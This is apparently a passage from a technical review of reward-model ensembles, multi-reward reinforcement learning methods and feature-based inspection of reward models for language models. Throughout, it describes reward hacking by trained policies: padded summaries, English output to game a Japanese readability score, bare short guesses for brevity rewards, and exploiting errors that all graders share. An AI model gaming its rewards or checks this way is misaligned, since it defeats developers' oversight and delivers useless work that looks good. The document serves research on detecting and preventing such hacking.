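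The artificial label noise probably makes ensembles look better than they are. Mislabelling pairs at random weakens the evidence in the comparisons without pushing reward models towards any particular feature, whereas human mistakes often push them towards one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note that human judges often fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points and politeness.

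The choice of gold model can also matter. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two learned judges from different model families as stand-ins for true quality. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A defence tested on open-ended prompts could therefore look effective when scored by one judge and harmful when scored by the other.

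### Ensembles trained on human comparisons

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained their reward models on human annotations and reached a less favourable verdict on ensembles than Coste and colleagues. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would be too similar. To test this, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size let them compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not.

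The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. The preference comparisons used for training had determined how a reward model should score typical responses, but not the unusual ones that optimisation selects.

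Pretraining the ensemble's members separately improved its choices. The researchers let each grader choose the best of several summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy. The rate was 85.3% for an average single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. But the larger reward model had learned from the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, as a judge. The ensembles still did better than single reward models, but this test revealed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

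Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the trained policies wrote. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the data for a helpful assistant, but roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Training against a single reward model produced similar changes, so combining the models' scores did not prevent them.

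The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from their training data. A policy can move into regions where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The models then agree, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models also takes five times as much computation as a single model to score each response. Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this by averaging the models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, to produce a single network. Averaging the weights of most pairs of neural networks would produce a network that doesn't work, but the method works when the reward models all start from the same pretrained language model. Fine-tuning then leaves them close enough that a blend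 of two is at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies, weighted in the same proportions.

Each fine-tuning run memorises some mislabelled examples in its own way. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the runs' weights cancels much of this memorisation and keeps the patterns that every run has learned, whereas averaging their scores preserves the memorised errors. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the weight-averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, by an automated measure of preference. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, kept a separate control reward higher for longer but only delayed its collapse.

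The same argument suggests why the collapse still happens. If people consistently choose longer summaries, every run learns to favour length, and weight averaging preserves what all the runs learned. The method also depends on shared pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found makes reward models too similar. Ramé and colleagues add some variety by starting the runs from different checkpoints of the original fine-tuning, but they can't pretrain the models separately without losing the property that makes averaging possible.

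### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three graders each wrongly approve 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve a given bad answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if an optimiser tries 1,000 independent bad answers, the chance that at least one gets past all three graders is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

Suppose that half of each grader's errors are shared. On 5% of bad answers, all three graders are wrong together. On the rest, each grader errs independently about 5.3% of the time, so its total error rate is still 10%. The joint error rate is now just over 5%, fifty times higher than before. The table shows how many attempts an optimiser needs for at least an even chance of success.

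| Graders | Joint error rate, independent | Attempts needed | Joint error rate, half shared | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 | 10% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 693 | 5% | 14 |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 69,000 | 5% | 14 |

Each extra grader multiplies the optimiser's work by ten if the graders' errors are independent. But when half the errors are shared, going from three graders to five, or even to five hundred, has almost no benefit.

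*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for reward models. It treats each ensemble member as a random draw from one training process and averages the members' scores. As the number of members n grows, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many members. If that average reward model is correct, a large ensemble is as good as the true reward. If it adds 0.2 points for every 50 words, even a large ensemble produces a policy that pads its summaries.

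Disagreement among the members can't reveal a bias they all share. Suppose five reward models all give a padded summary a score of 9. Their scores would be the same whether the summary deserves a 9 or deserves a 5 and all five overrate it. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting a shared error requires either outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the errors. If there is only one outside measure, its random noise looks exactly like an error that all the members share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve that problem, but such pairs are hard to find. An exact answer checker and a learned judge are more plausible candidates than two similar language models.

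### How independent graders are in practice

The standard measure of shared error is the effective number of graders. If J graders are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, they reduce random error as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective number of about 1.5 for panels of four reward models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the errors of nine language models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of those shared errors came from overusing the label "contradiction",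 which was the right answer for only 16.5% of items.

Those figures describe fixed sets of answers. The problem is worse during training, because the policy moves towards whatever the graders jointly overrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgement of several language models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with the single evaluator.

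Afrin and Shihab also used GSM8K, where an exact check of the final answer provides a true reward without a gold model. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and panels of up to five reward models chose one. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But choosing by the full panel's mean score gave a correct answer for only 10% of problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The worst-case rule reached 10.8%, and no rule was reliably better than the mean. This was one task with a very weak policy, so the exact percentages won't carry over to larger models.

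Coste and colleagues needed a cautious aggregation rule to prevent over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did about as well as any other rule and that the minimum was generally worse. This apparent disagreement probably comes from differences in the reward models' errors. A cautious rule helps when one reward model is wrong and the others are right, which random mislabelling makes more likely. When all the models overrate a response by the same amount, the mean and the minimum are both too high by that amount.

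Using reward models from different developers also does not guarantee independence. Fein and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence.

### Rewards written independently by several people

These ensembles all learn a reward from data, and much of their shared error comes from shared data or pretraining. In a funding application on Manifund, *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley propose instead that several practitioners read the same task description and each write a reward for it. A multi-objective algorithm would then train one agent on all the rewards at once, for example by maximising the worst result across them.

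These rewards all describe the same task, unlike those that Vamplew and colleagues reviewed, which represent people with different wishes. A conflict between rewards for the same task is a sign of a mistake, as it is in an ensemble. Suppose three people write rewards for a cleaning robot. The first rewards each gram of dirt the robot collects, the second rewards a floor that looks clean to a camera, and the third rewards having little dirt left at the end of the day. A robot that empties its bag onto the carpet and collects the dirt again does well on the first reward but poorly on the others, so the worst-case rule gives it a low score.

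The worst case depends on the units, however, and three people will rarely choose the same ones. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recognise this problem and plan to compare the worst-case rule with means, medians and social welfare functions. They would train agents in environments where the true reward is known but hidden from the agent, and check whether the combined rewards do better than each person's reward alone.

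Part of the case for the idea comes from a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues, *The perils of trial-and-error reward design*, which found that even experienced practitioners often write faulty rewards. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley take its analysis to suggest that strongly correlated faults are very unlikely. But Booth and colleagues also reported that the experts they observed typically judged how good each action is in each situation, although reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time. A designer who does this might give a robot a point for every second it spends near the exit, because being near the exit is good. The robot then learns to wait there and never leave. If all the designers reason this way, the worst-case rule also rewards waiting.

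The other precedent is multi-version software. In the late 1980s, NASA used several independent specifications and implementations of the same program to expose mistakes by comparing their outputs. The underlying assumption, stated in the funding application, is that people who derive solutions independently will make independent errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested this assumption in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to a single specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same test cases much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This is likely because some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, so people working separately still make mistakes in the same places.

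Joint failures are more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in ordinary software, because a policy in training searches for behaviour that scores well on every reward. Even a rare joint error matters if the policy can find it. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, chose their test cases at random, and an aircraft does not search for a sensor reading that will make all its programs fail at once.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also plan to have language models write some of the rewards. This would make it easy to collect hundreds of them, but the correlations that Kohli measured suggest that hundreds might be no more useful than a few independent ones. Their planned experiment, which would recruit about 100 people for a more complex task, could compare how often people's rewards and language models' rewards fail on the same behaviour.

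## Experiments that train language models on several different rewards

Developers more often combine rewards for different goals, such as correctness, brevity and readability. When these goals conflict, training often balances them differently from what the developer's reward weights would suggest.

### Holding each reward at its useful limit

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) carried out what they believe was the first study of over-optimisation with combined rewards, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the line a person had written. The other used a classifier to check whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of several other automatic measures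 of the text's quality and variety as a substitute for the true reward.

When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which it began to fall a proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score across both rewards, and it peaked at different reward values from the two proxy points. Raising one reward also changes the other, so a developer cannot find each reward's limit separately and then add the rewards together.

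Their remedy replaces fixed weights with targets. Suppose the housing association finds that its coverage score stops tracking quality above 8 and its accuracy score above 9. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting model while requiring a coverage score of exactly 8 and an accuracy score of exactly 9. The weight on coverage grows while coverage is below 8 and shrinks while it is above 8. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes coverage back down. A looser version sets only minimum scores, so one score can rise past its limit while training continues to raise the others.

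Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores with this approach. But finding the targets requires some measurements of the true reward, either across several complete runs or repeatedly during one. The method suits a developer who can collect human ratings occasionally but not constantly.

### Why the most variable reward takes over

Many developers simply add their rewards together and run GRPO on the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that this gives the most influence to whichever reward varies most. When rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

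σᵢ / σ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. Suppose accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 1 and coverage scores 5. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.1. The advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with coverage but only 0.20 with accuracy, even though the association gave them equal weight.

The researchers saw the consequences when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, scored the translation's accuracy, and the other scored its readability with a formula for Japanese text. With GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, it wrote a simpler sentence in English. This scored 0.99 for readability, close to full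 marks, although the model had not translated anything.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the advantage, whatever their units. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared each trained model's translations with those of its starting model. It preferred the trained Llama model's translations 35.6% of the time after GRPO and 68.8% after MO-GRPO. The other two models trained on Japanese did improve under GRPO, but MO-GRPO had the higher win rate in all five combinations of model and target language.

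Separate normalisation reduced the readability formula's influence on training but did not fix the formula, which would still give English text a high score. The method can also give too much influence to a poor reward. If the accuracy scores in a group differ only through noise, dividing by their tiny spread makes the noise count as much as a real difference in coverage.

### Easy rewards come first

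GDPO, a method from NVIDIA, also normalises each reward separately. It then rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch, so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO discards useful information. If one of two responses satisfies neither of two rewards, GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it satisfies one reward or both. Before the batch rescaling, GDPO gives that response twice as much advantage for satisfying both as for satisfying one.

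GDPO can lose information too. If every response in a group satisfies exactly one of two yes-or-no rewards, each response's two normalised scores are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they add up to zero. A group made up of long correct answers and short wrong ones therefore gives the policy no training signal, although Liu and colleagues cite a group of this kind as one where GDPO preserves a difference.

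In five runs on a tool-use task, GDPO raised a small model's average accuracy to 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and produced the correct format more often. The researchers then trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and under both methods a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered better under GDPO.

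Training lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO. The share of its responses over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and to 0.2% with GDPO.

Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. The GDPO model's AIME score rose to 57.7%, above its starting score, and 12.3% of its responses exceeded the length limit.

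### A model of two competing rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why treating rewards equally tends to favour the easier one. Their model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity, each of which is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses between three actions. The primary action attempts the task properly. The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, as a bare guess always earns a brevity reward. The third action earns nothing.

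Two probabilities determine the outcomes. Compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and is the same for the auxiliary and primary actions. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that the primary action earns the primary reward when it does not earn both rewards. With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
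| Both rewards | 10% | 10% |
| Auxiliary reward only | 90% | 0% |
| Primary reward only | 0% | 81% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |
| Average sum of rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The true reward in the last row gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1. By this measure the primary action is more than four times as good as the auxiliary action, but the sum of the rewards is 0.09 higher for the auxiliary action. This difference comes entirely from the 9% of cases in which a proper attempt fails and earns nothing, whereas a guess always earns some reward.

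Li and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same result if the two rewards are swapped, as long as it scores one success higher than none and two at least as high as one. If η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update eventually moves all probability to the auxiliary action, even if the policy initially strongly favours the primary one. This counts as reward hacking only if the primary action has the higher true reward. If people valued brevity as much as correctness, the auxiliary action would be the right choice here.

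The theorem gives the final outcome but not how long it takes. In a simulation of this example, the true reward first rose as the policy stopped choosing the action that earns nothing, then fell as the policy shifted to the auxiliary action. The policy took about 10,000 updates to choose the auxiliary action 99% of the time. With other settings it took a million, so a real run could end before the true reward falls. The theorem also does not cover MO-GRPO, which does not combine the rewards into one number before normalising. In the simulation, MO-GRPO also ended with the auxiliary action when compatibility was 0.1, but from the same start it kept the primary action when compatibility was 0.2.

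Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.8 would solve this example, because the averages would become 0.90 for the auxiliary action and 0.99 for the primary one. But a smaller weight can fail on harder problems, where a group of responses may contain no correct answer. Suppose one of eight responses is a short guess and the other seven earn no reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the guess has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, whether brevity has a weight of 1 or 0.001. In simulations where no response could earn both rewards and ρ was 0.2, even a weight of 0.001 led to the auxiliary action.

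### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues propose trust-anchored gating, which pays the auxiliary reward only when a response also earns the primary one. With two rewards, the training score is

P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ),

where P is the primary reward, A is the auxiliary reward and λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With λ at 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. In the example above, the auxiliary action now averages 0.10 and the primary action 0.505. The researchers prove that, with the right reward as primary, the average GRPO update converges on the primary action for any positive λ, provided ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

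The worst-case rule, which takes the lower of the two rewards, would not achieve this. It gives a correct but long answer a reward of zero, and both actions average 0.10 because each earns both rewards 10% of the time.

In their main mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues paired a reward for correctness with one of two auxiliary rewards. One favoured responses under 200 tokens. The other imitated a faulty grader by rewarding any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The measure, pass@4, is the share of new problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

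| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the equal sum, the model stopped solving problems and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. With gating, it kept most of its accuracy, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the negative-answer reward at this size but did not transfer to the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and had a pass@4 of 0.040.

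The researchers also adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training, with a target of at least 50% short responses. Once the policy exceeded the target, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty updates, which left only the correctness reward. The brevity run still ended with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222, probably because the policy was by then writing so few full solutions that GRPO had almost none to reinforce. This suggests that removing a harmful reward may come too late, although the experiment did not test the original method with proxy points. A weak KL penalty did not prevent the collapse either, and a strong one stopped the model from learning much.

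The experiment probably exaggerates how much damage an ordinary brevity reward would do. It cut responses off at 512 tokens, and the starting model averaged 497, so many of its solutions were presumably incomplete. This would explain why bare guesses beat the starting model. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and a 30-billion-parameter model, final single-attempt accuracy was 0.579 for the equal sum, 0.663 for gating and 0.708 for correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, accuracy still collapsed at that size, falling to 0.044 after matching the correctness-only run for most of training, so a shorter trial would have missed the problem.

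Models trained with gating were less accurate than those trained on correctness alone. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy was 0.438, compared with 0.503 after training on correctness alone. About 37% of its responses were short and wrong, up from 8%. Wrong answers earned nothing for being short, but the model apparently learned to write briefly even on problems that needed more work. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.627 with gating and 0.766 with correctness alone. The gated result was barely above the range of 0.55 to 0.62 that Li and colleagues give for the equal sum and a few similar runs.

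The gains were clearer for programming, where the extra reward was for speed. With the equal sum, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell to 0.350, and many of its programs were fast but wrong. With gating, pass@4 reached 0.595, about the same as with training on correctness alone, and the programs ran about 11% faster on average.

### Choosing which reward comes first

Gating requires a primary reward, which Li and colleagues choose automatically. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, using KL divergence per token. The reward that moves the model least becomes the primary one. They reason that an exploit usually involves behaviour the starting model almost never shows, such as answering every problem with the same negative number.

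This method picked correctness in all eight combinations of model size and auxiliary reward tested in mathematics and programming. The auxiliary rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. However, these auxiliary rewards all had extreme shortcuts, and correctness was measured by an exact check or a set of tests. The result is less convincing for rewards whose exploits look ordinary.

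In the researchers' simplified model, the divergence after full training is −log p₀, where p₀ is how often the starting model already took the favoured action. If the starting model wrote a bare guess 20% of the time and a full solution 5% of the time, the brevity reward would have a divergence of 1.6 and the correctness reward a divergence of 3.0, so the method would choose brevity. The housing association has a similar problem because its starting model may already write padded summaries. A reward biased towards length could therefore change the model very little, while a reward for checking facts might require a large change.

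The choice also depends on dividing by response length. For Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, the divergence per token was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. If the copies wrote about 9 and 300 tokens, as the fully trained models did, their divergences per response would be about 38 and 300, and the ranking would reverse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. For most mathematics and programming tasks, a developer already knows that correctness comes first. The method would be most useful where the priority is unclear, but the experiments did not test such a case.

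### Adjusting the weights during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a similar collapse with three ordinary rewards for mathematics: accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of a run with equal weights, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. The policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. As these filled each group of sampled answers, GRPO had fewer correct answers to reinforce.

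The method changes the weight of each reward during training. A reward gains weight if its average is lower than the others', if its scores fluctuate a lot relative to that average, or if it has stopped improving. The method multiplies these three signals, so a reward gains the most weight when all three conditions hold.

The average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5% after training with fixed equal weights on the rewards. With adaptive weights, accuracy rose to 60.7%, but the format and length scores were lower than with fixed weights, at 70.2 against 94.4 for format and 69.3 against 94.2 for length. The simple average of the three scores was therefore higher with fixed weights (75.4) than with adaptive weights (66.8). The adaptive run is better only if accuracy matters more than format and length, as it surely does for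 mathematics, but equal weights give all three the same importance.

GDPO with fixed weights reached 52.5%, so normalising the rewards separately recovered much of the lost accuracy but left the model below its starting point. GRPO reached only 45.9% when accuracy had twice the weight of each other reward. DeepSeek-Math-7B, however, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with equal weights and to 18.6% with adaptive weights.

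Adaptive weighting made little difference for open-ended questions, where the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The average score on new prompts was 79.5 with adaptive weights and 78.9 with fixed ones. The three rewards tend to rise together, which leaves little imbalance to correct. The same reward model produced all three rewards and scored the final test, so the evaluation could not reveal a flaw in that model.

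Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid. This matters because a reward can lag for a good reason. In Li and colleagues' negative-answer experiment, less than 1% of the starting model's answers were negative, so an adaptive rule would probably have given the faulty reward more weight.

### Why some models improve on every objective

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine existing ways of combining rewards and one of their own. They say a run shows interference if one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. On a mathematics benchmark with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B,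 eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives.

When the researchers trained the Qwen2.5 base model on a simple weighted sum of the objectives, its accuracy fell by 0.141 from its peak but still ended far above its starting level. Its final accuracy was 0.359, compared with 0.535 when they trained it on accuracy alone. Accuracy-only training also led to a decline after the peak, but of only 0.059, so most of the decline with the weighted sum came from combining the objectives and not from instability in training.

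To explain this, Lu and Jiang derive a rule for a single small, idealised update. An objective improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, meaning that responses which do well on one tend to do well on the other, and gets worse if the covariance is negative. Suppose 30% of a model's responses are correct but long, 60% are short and wrong, and 10% earn nothing. If correctness and brevity each earn one point, the covariance between correctness and the combined score is +0.03, so correctness improves slightly. Adding a one-point format reward that only the short, wrong responses earn changes the covariance to −0.15, so correctness falls. This happens even though the format reward is accurate, because it raises the combined score of the short, wrong responses.

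The rule describes only the next update and missed some large declines. In the mathematics runs, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, yet accuracy fell from about 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang suggest that models also differ in how likely they are to produce the best response. A model that rarely produces it gets a weak signal and can stall on easier objectives. This explanation fits the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but their theorem only gives conditions under which training succeeds and does not establish the cause.

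The paper's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. At COVER's strongest setting on the Qwen2.5 base model, final accuracy was 0.435 instead of 0.358, and the accuracy objective ended with 74% of the total weight. COVER works best when an objective declines gradually, because it then has time to raise that objective's weight.

### When an extra reward helps

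An extra reward is safest when doing the main task well almost guarantees earning it. Liu and colleagues added a third reward to their GDPO programming experiments, for code that runs without errors. A program has to run to pass its tests, so the new reward supported the main one. On one benchmark, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the test pass rate barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. On another, the share with errors fell from 36.2% to 28%, but the pass rate also dropped, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

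The risk is greatest when a policy can earn the extra reward without attempting the task. For example, it can earn a reward for brevity by giving only a guess, a reward for speed by writing a program that exits immediately, and a reward based on a formula for readable Japanese by writing in English. These rewards measured desirable qualities of good responses but also gave high scores to useless ones.

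Gating removes this opportunity only if the primary reward measures the right thing. Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarise news articles with rewards that included coverage and faithfulness to the source. Its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054, but faithfulness rose because such short summaries contain little that could be wrong. COVER did not prevent this shrinkage. If the housing association made accuracy its primary reward and rewarded brevity only when a summary was accurate, a summary this short would earn both rewards. Making coverage primary would prevent this, but a model that exploited a flaw in the coverage score would then earn the other rewards too.

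The mathematics and programming experiments avoid this difficulty because their correctness rewards come from known answers or test suites, which are usually close to the true reward. Their extra rewards add a second quality, such as brevity, rather than correct a flaw in the correctness reward. Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment is closer to the association's situation because neither the accuracy score nor the readability formula was reliable alone. Balancing the two produced translations that an outside judge preferred, but the researchers still discovered the flaw in the readability formula by reading what the trained model wrote.

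## Inspection studies of what reward models respond to

Ichihara and colleagues could in principle have spotted the flaw in their readability formula by reading it before training. A reward model has no such formula to read because its preferences are spread across billions of weights, so researchers look for them in its activations. *RewardExplainer* (2026) separates reward models designed to give several interpretable scores from methods that explain an existing model afterwards. With either approach, researchers can explain an answer's score without making the model rank more benchmark answers correctly, and neither result shows that a policy trained on the reward will hack it less. Three methods based on sparse autoencoders, SAFER, SARM and SteerRM, are applied only to the reward model, while a fourth, IR³, also involves training policies.

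### From activations to named features

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers chosen to teach safety. They ran both answers in each pair through the reward model and recorded its activations at the last token of each sentence, three-quarters of the way through the network. At the last token, the model has the whole sentence as input, so the activations reflect the sentence's overall meaning more than any one word.

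A sparse autoencoder then converted each list of activations into the strengths of 16,384 features, kept the 64 largest and set the rest to zero. It rebuilt the activations by multiplying each remaining feature's strength by a fixed direction for that feature and adding the results. The researchers trained it first on general text and then on the safety data.

To find the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, Shi and colleagues gave each feature a contrast score,

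s = (a − b) / (a + b + C),

where a is the feature's total activation on preferred answers, b is its total on rejected answers, and C is the average of a + b over all features. If C is 400, a feature with totals of 900 and 300 scores 0.375. A rare feature with totals of 9 and 3 has the same ratio but scores only 0.015, so C keeps rare features from reaching the top of the list by chance.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to describe each of the top features, based on passages that activated it, and to rate the feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept 32 features rated 5, including one for refusing to give illegal guidance and one for disrespectful language. On a random sample of 500 features, human annotators gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

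This filter removes features that separate preferred from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety. That makes sense in a study of safety, but someone looking for exploits would want to keep them. For example, if residents usually preferred longer summaries, a length feature would have a high contrast score, but the filter would remove it.

A high contrast score also doesn't prove that the reward model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues tested this for one safety feature by multiplying its strength by five while the reward model scored answers. The scores of preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. This is good evidence that the feature affects the score, but the test covered only one feature and 40 pairs.

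### Testing features by changing the training data

Their main test used the features to select training data. They ranked the pairs by how much more the preferred answer activated safe features, and how much less it activated unsafe ones, than the rejected answer did. They swapped the preferred and rejected labels on the highest-ranked pairs and trained new reward models. For comparison, they swapped labels at random or on pairs chosen by the gap between the two answers' rewards. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known correct choices.

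| Labels swapped | How the pairs were chosen | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | Random | 93.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.5% | Reward gap | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| 0.5% | Safety features | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | Random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5% | Reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5% | Safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Swapping the labels on about 500 pairs selected using the features cut safety accuracy by 9 points and left chat accuracy almost unchanged, so these were evidently the pairs from which the reward model learns about safety. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rank the pairs directly worked much worse. With 5% of labels swapped, safety accuracy was still 91.9%, while chat accuracy fell to 76.8%.

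The evidence that the features can improve a reward model is weaker. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one, and removing more did not help. Swapping 0.5% of labels at random also raised the smaller model's score by 0.9 points, so differences of a point or two could partly be noise.

### Suppressing a preference for formatting

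In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with a suspected bias, that reward models prefer answers formatted in Markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold text. They generated 500 answers, each in a Markdown version and a plain-text version with the same wording. The two versions differ only in formatting, whereas preferred and rejected answers usually differ in many ways at once.

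The six reward models in the main test were all built on Llama 3.1, so the researchers could use sparse autoencoders that others had trained on that language model. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version and selected the top ten. The strongest candidates were mostly in the first few layers. Whenever a reward model scores an answer, SteerRM runs the model's activations through the autoencoder, sets these features to zero and passes the rebuilt activations on to the next layer, without changing the model's weights.

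Sun and colleagues tested the result on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

| Type of pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct answer has the more elaborate style | 88.1% | 83.0% |
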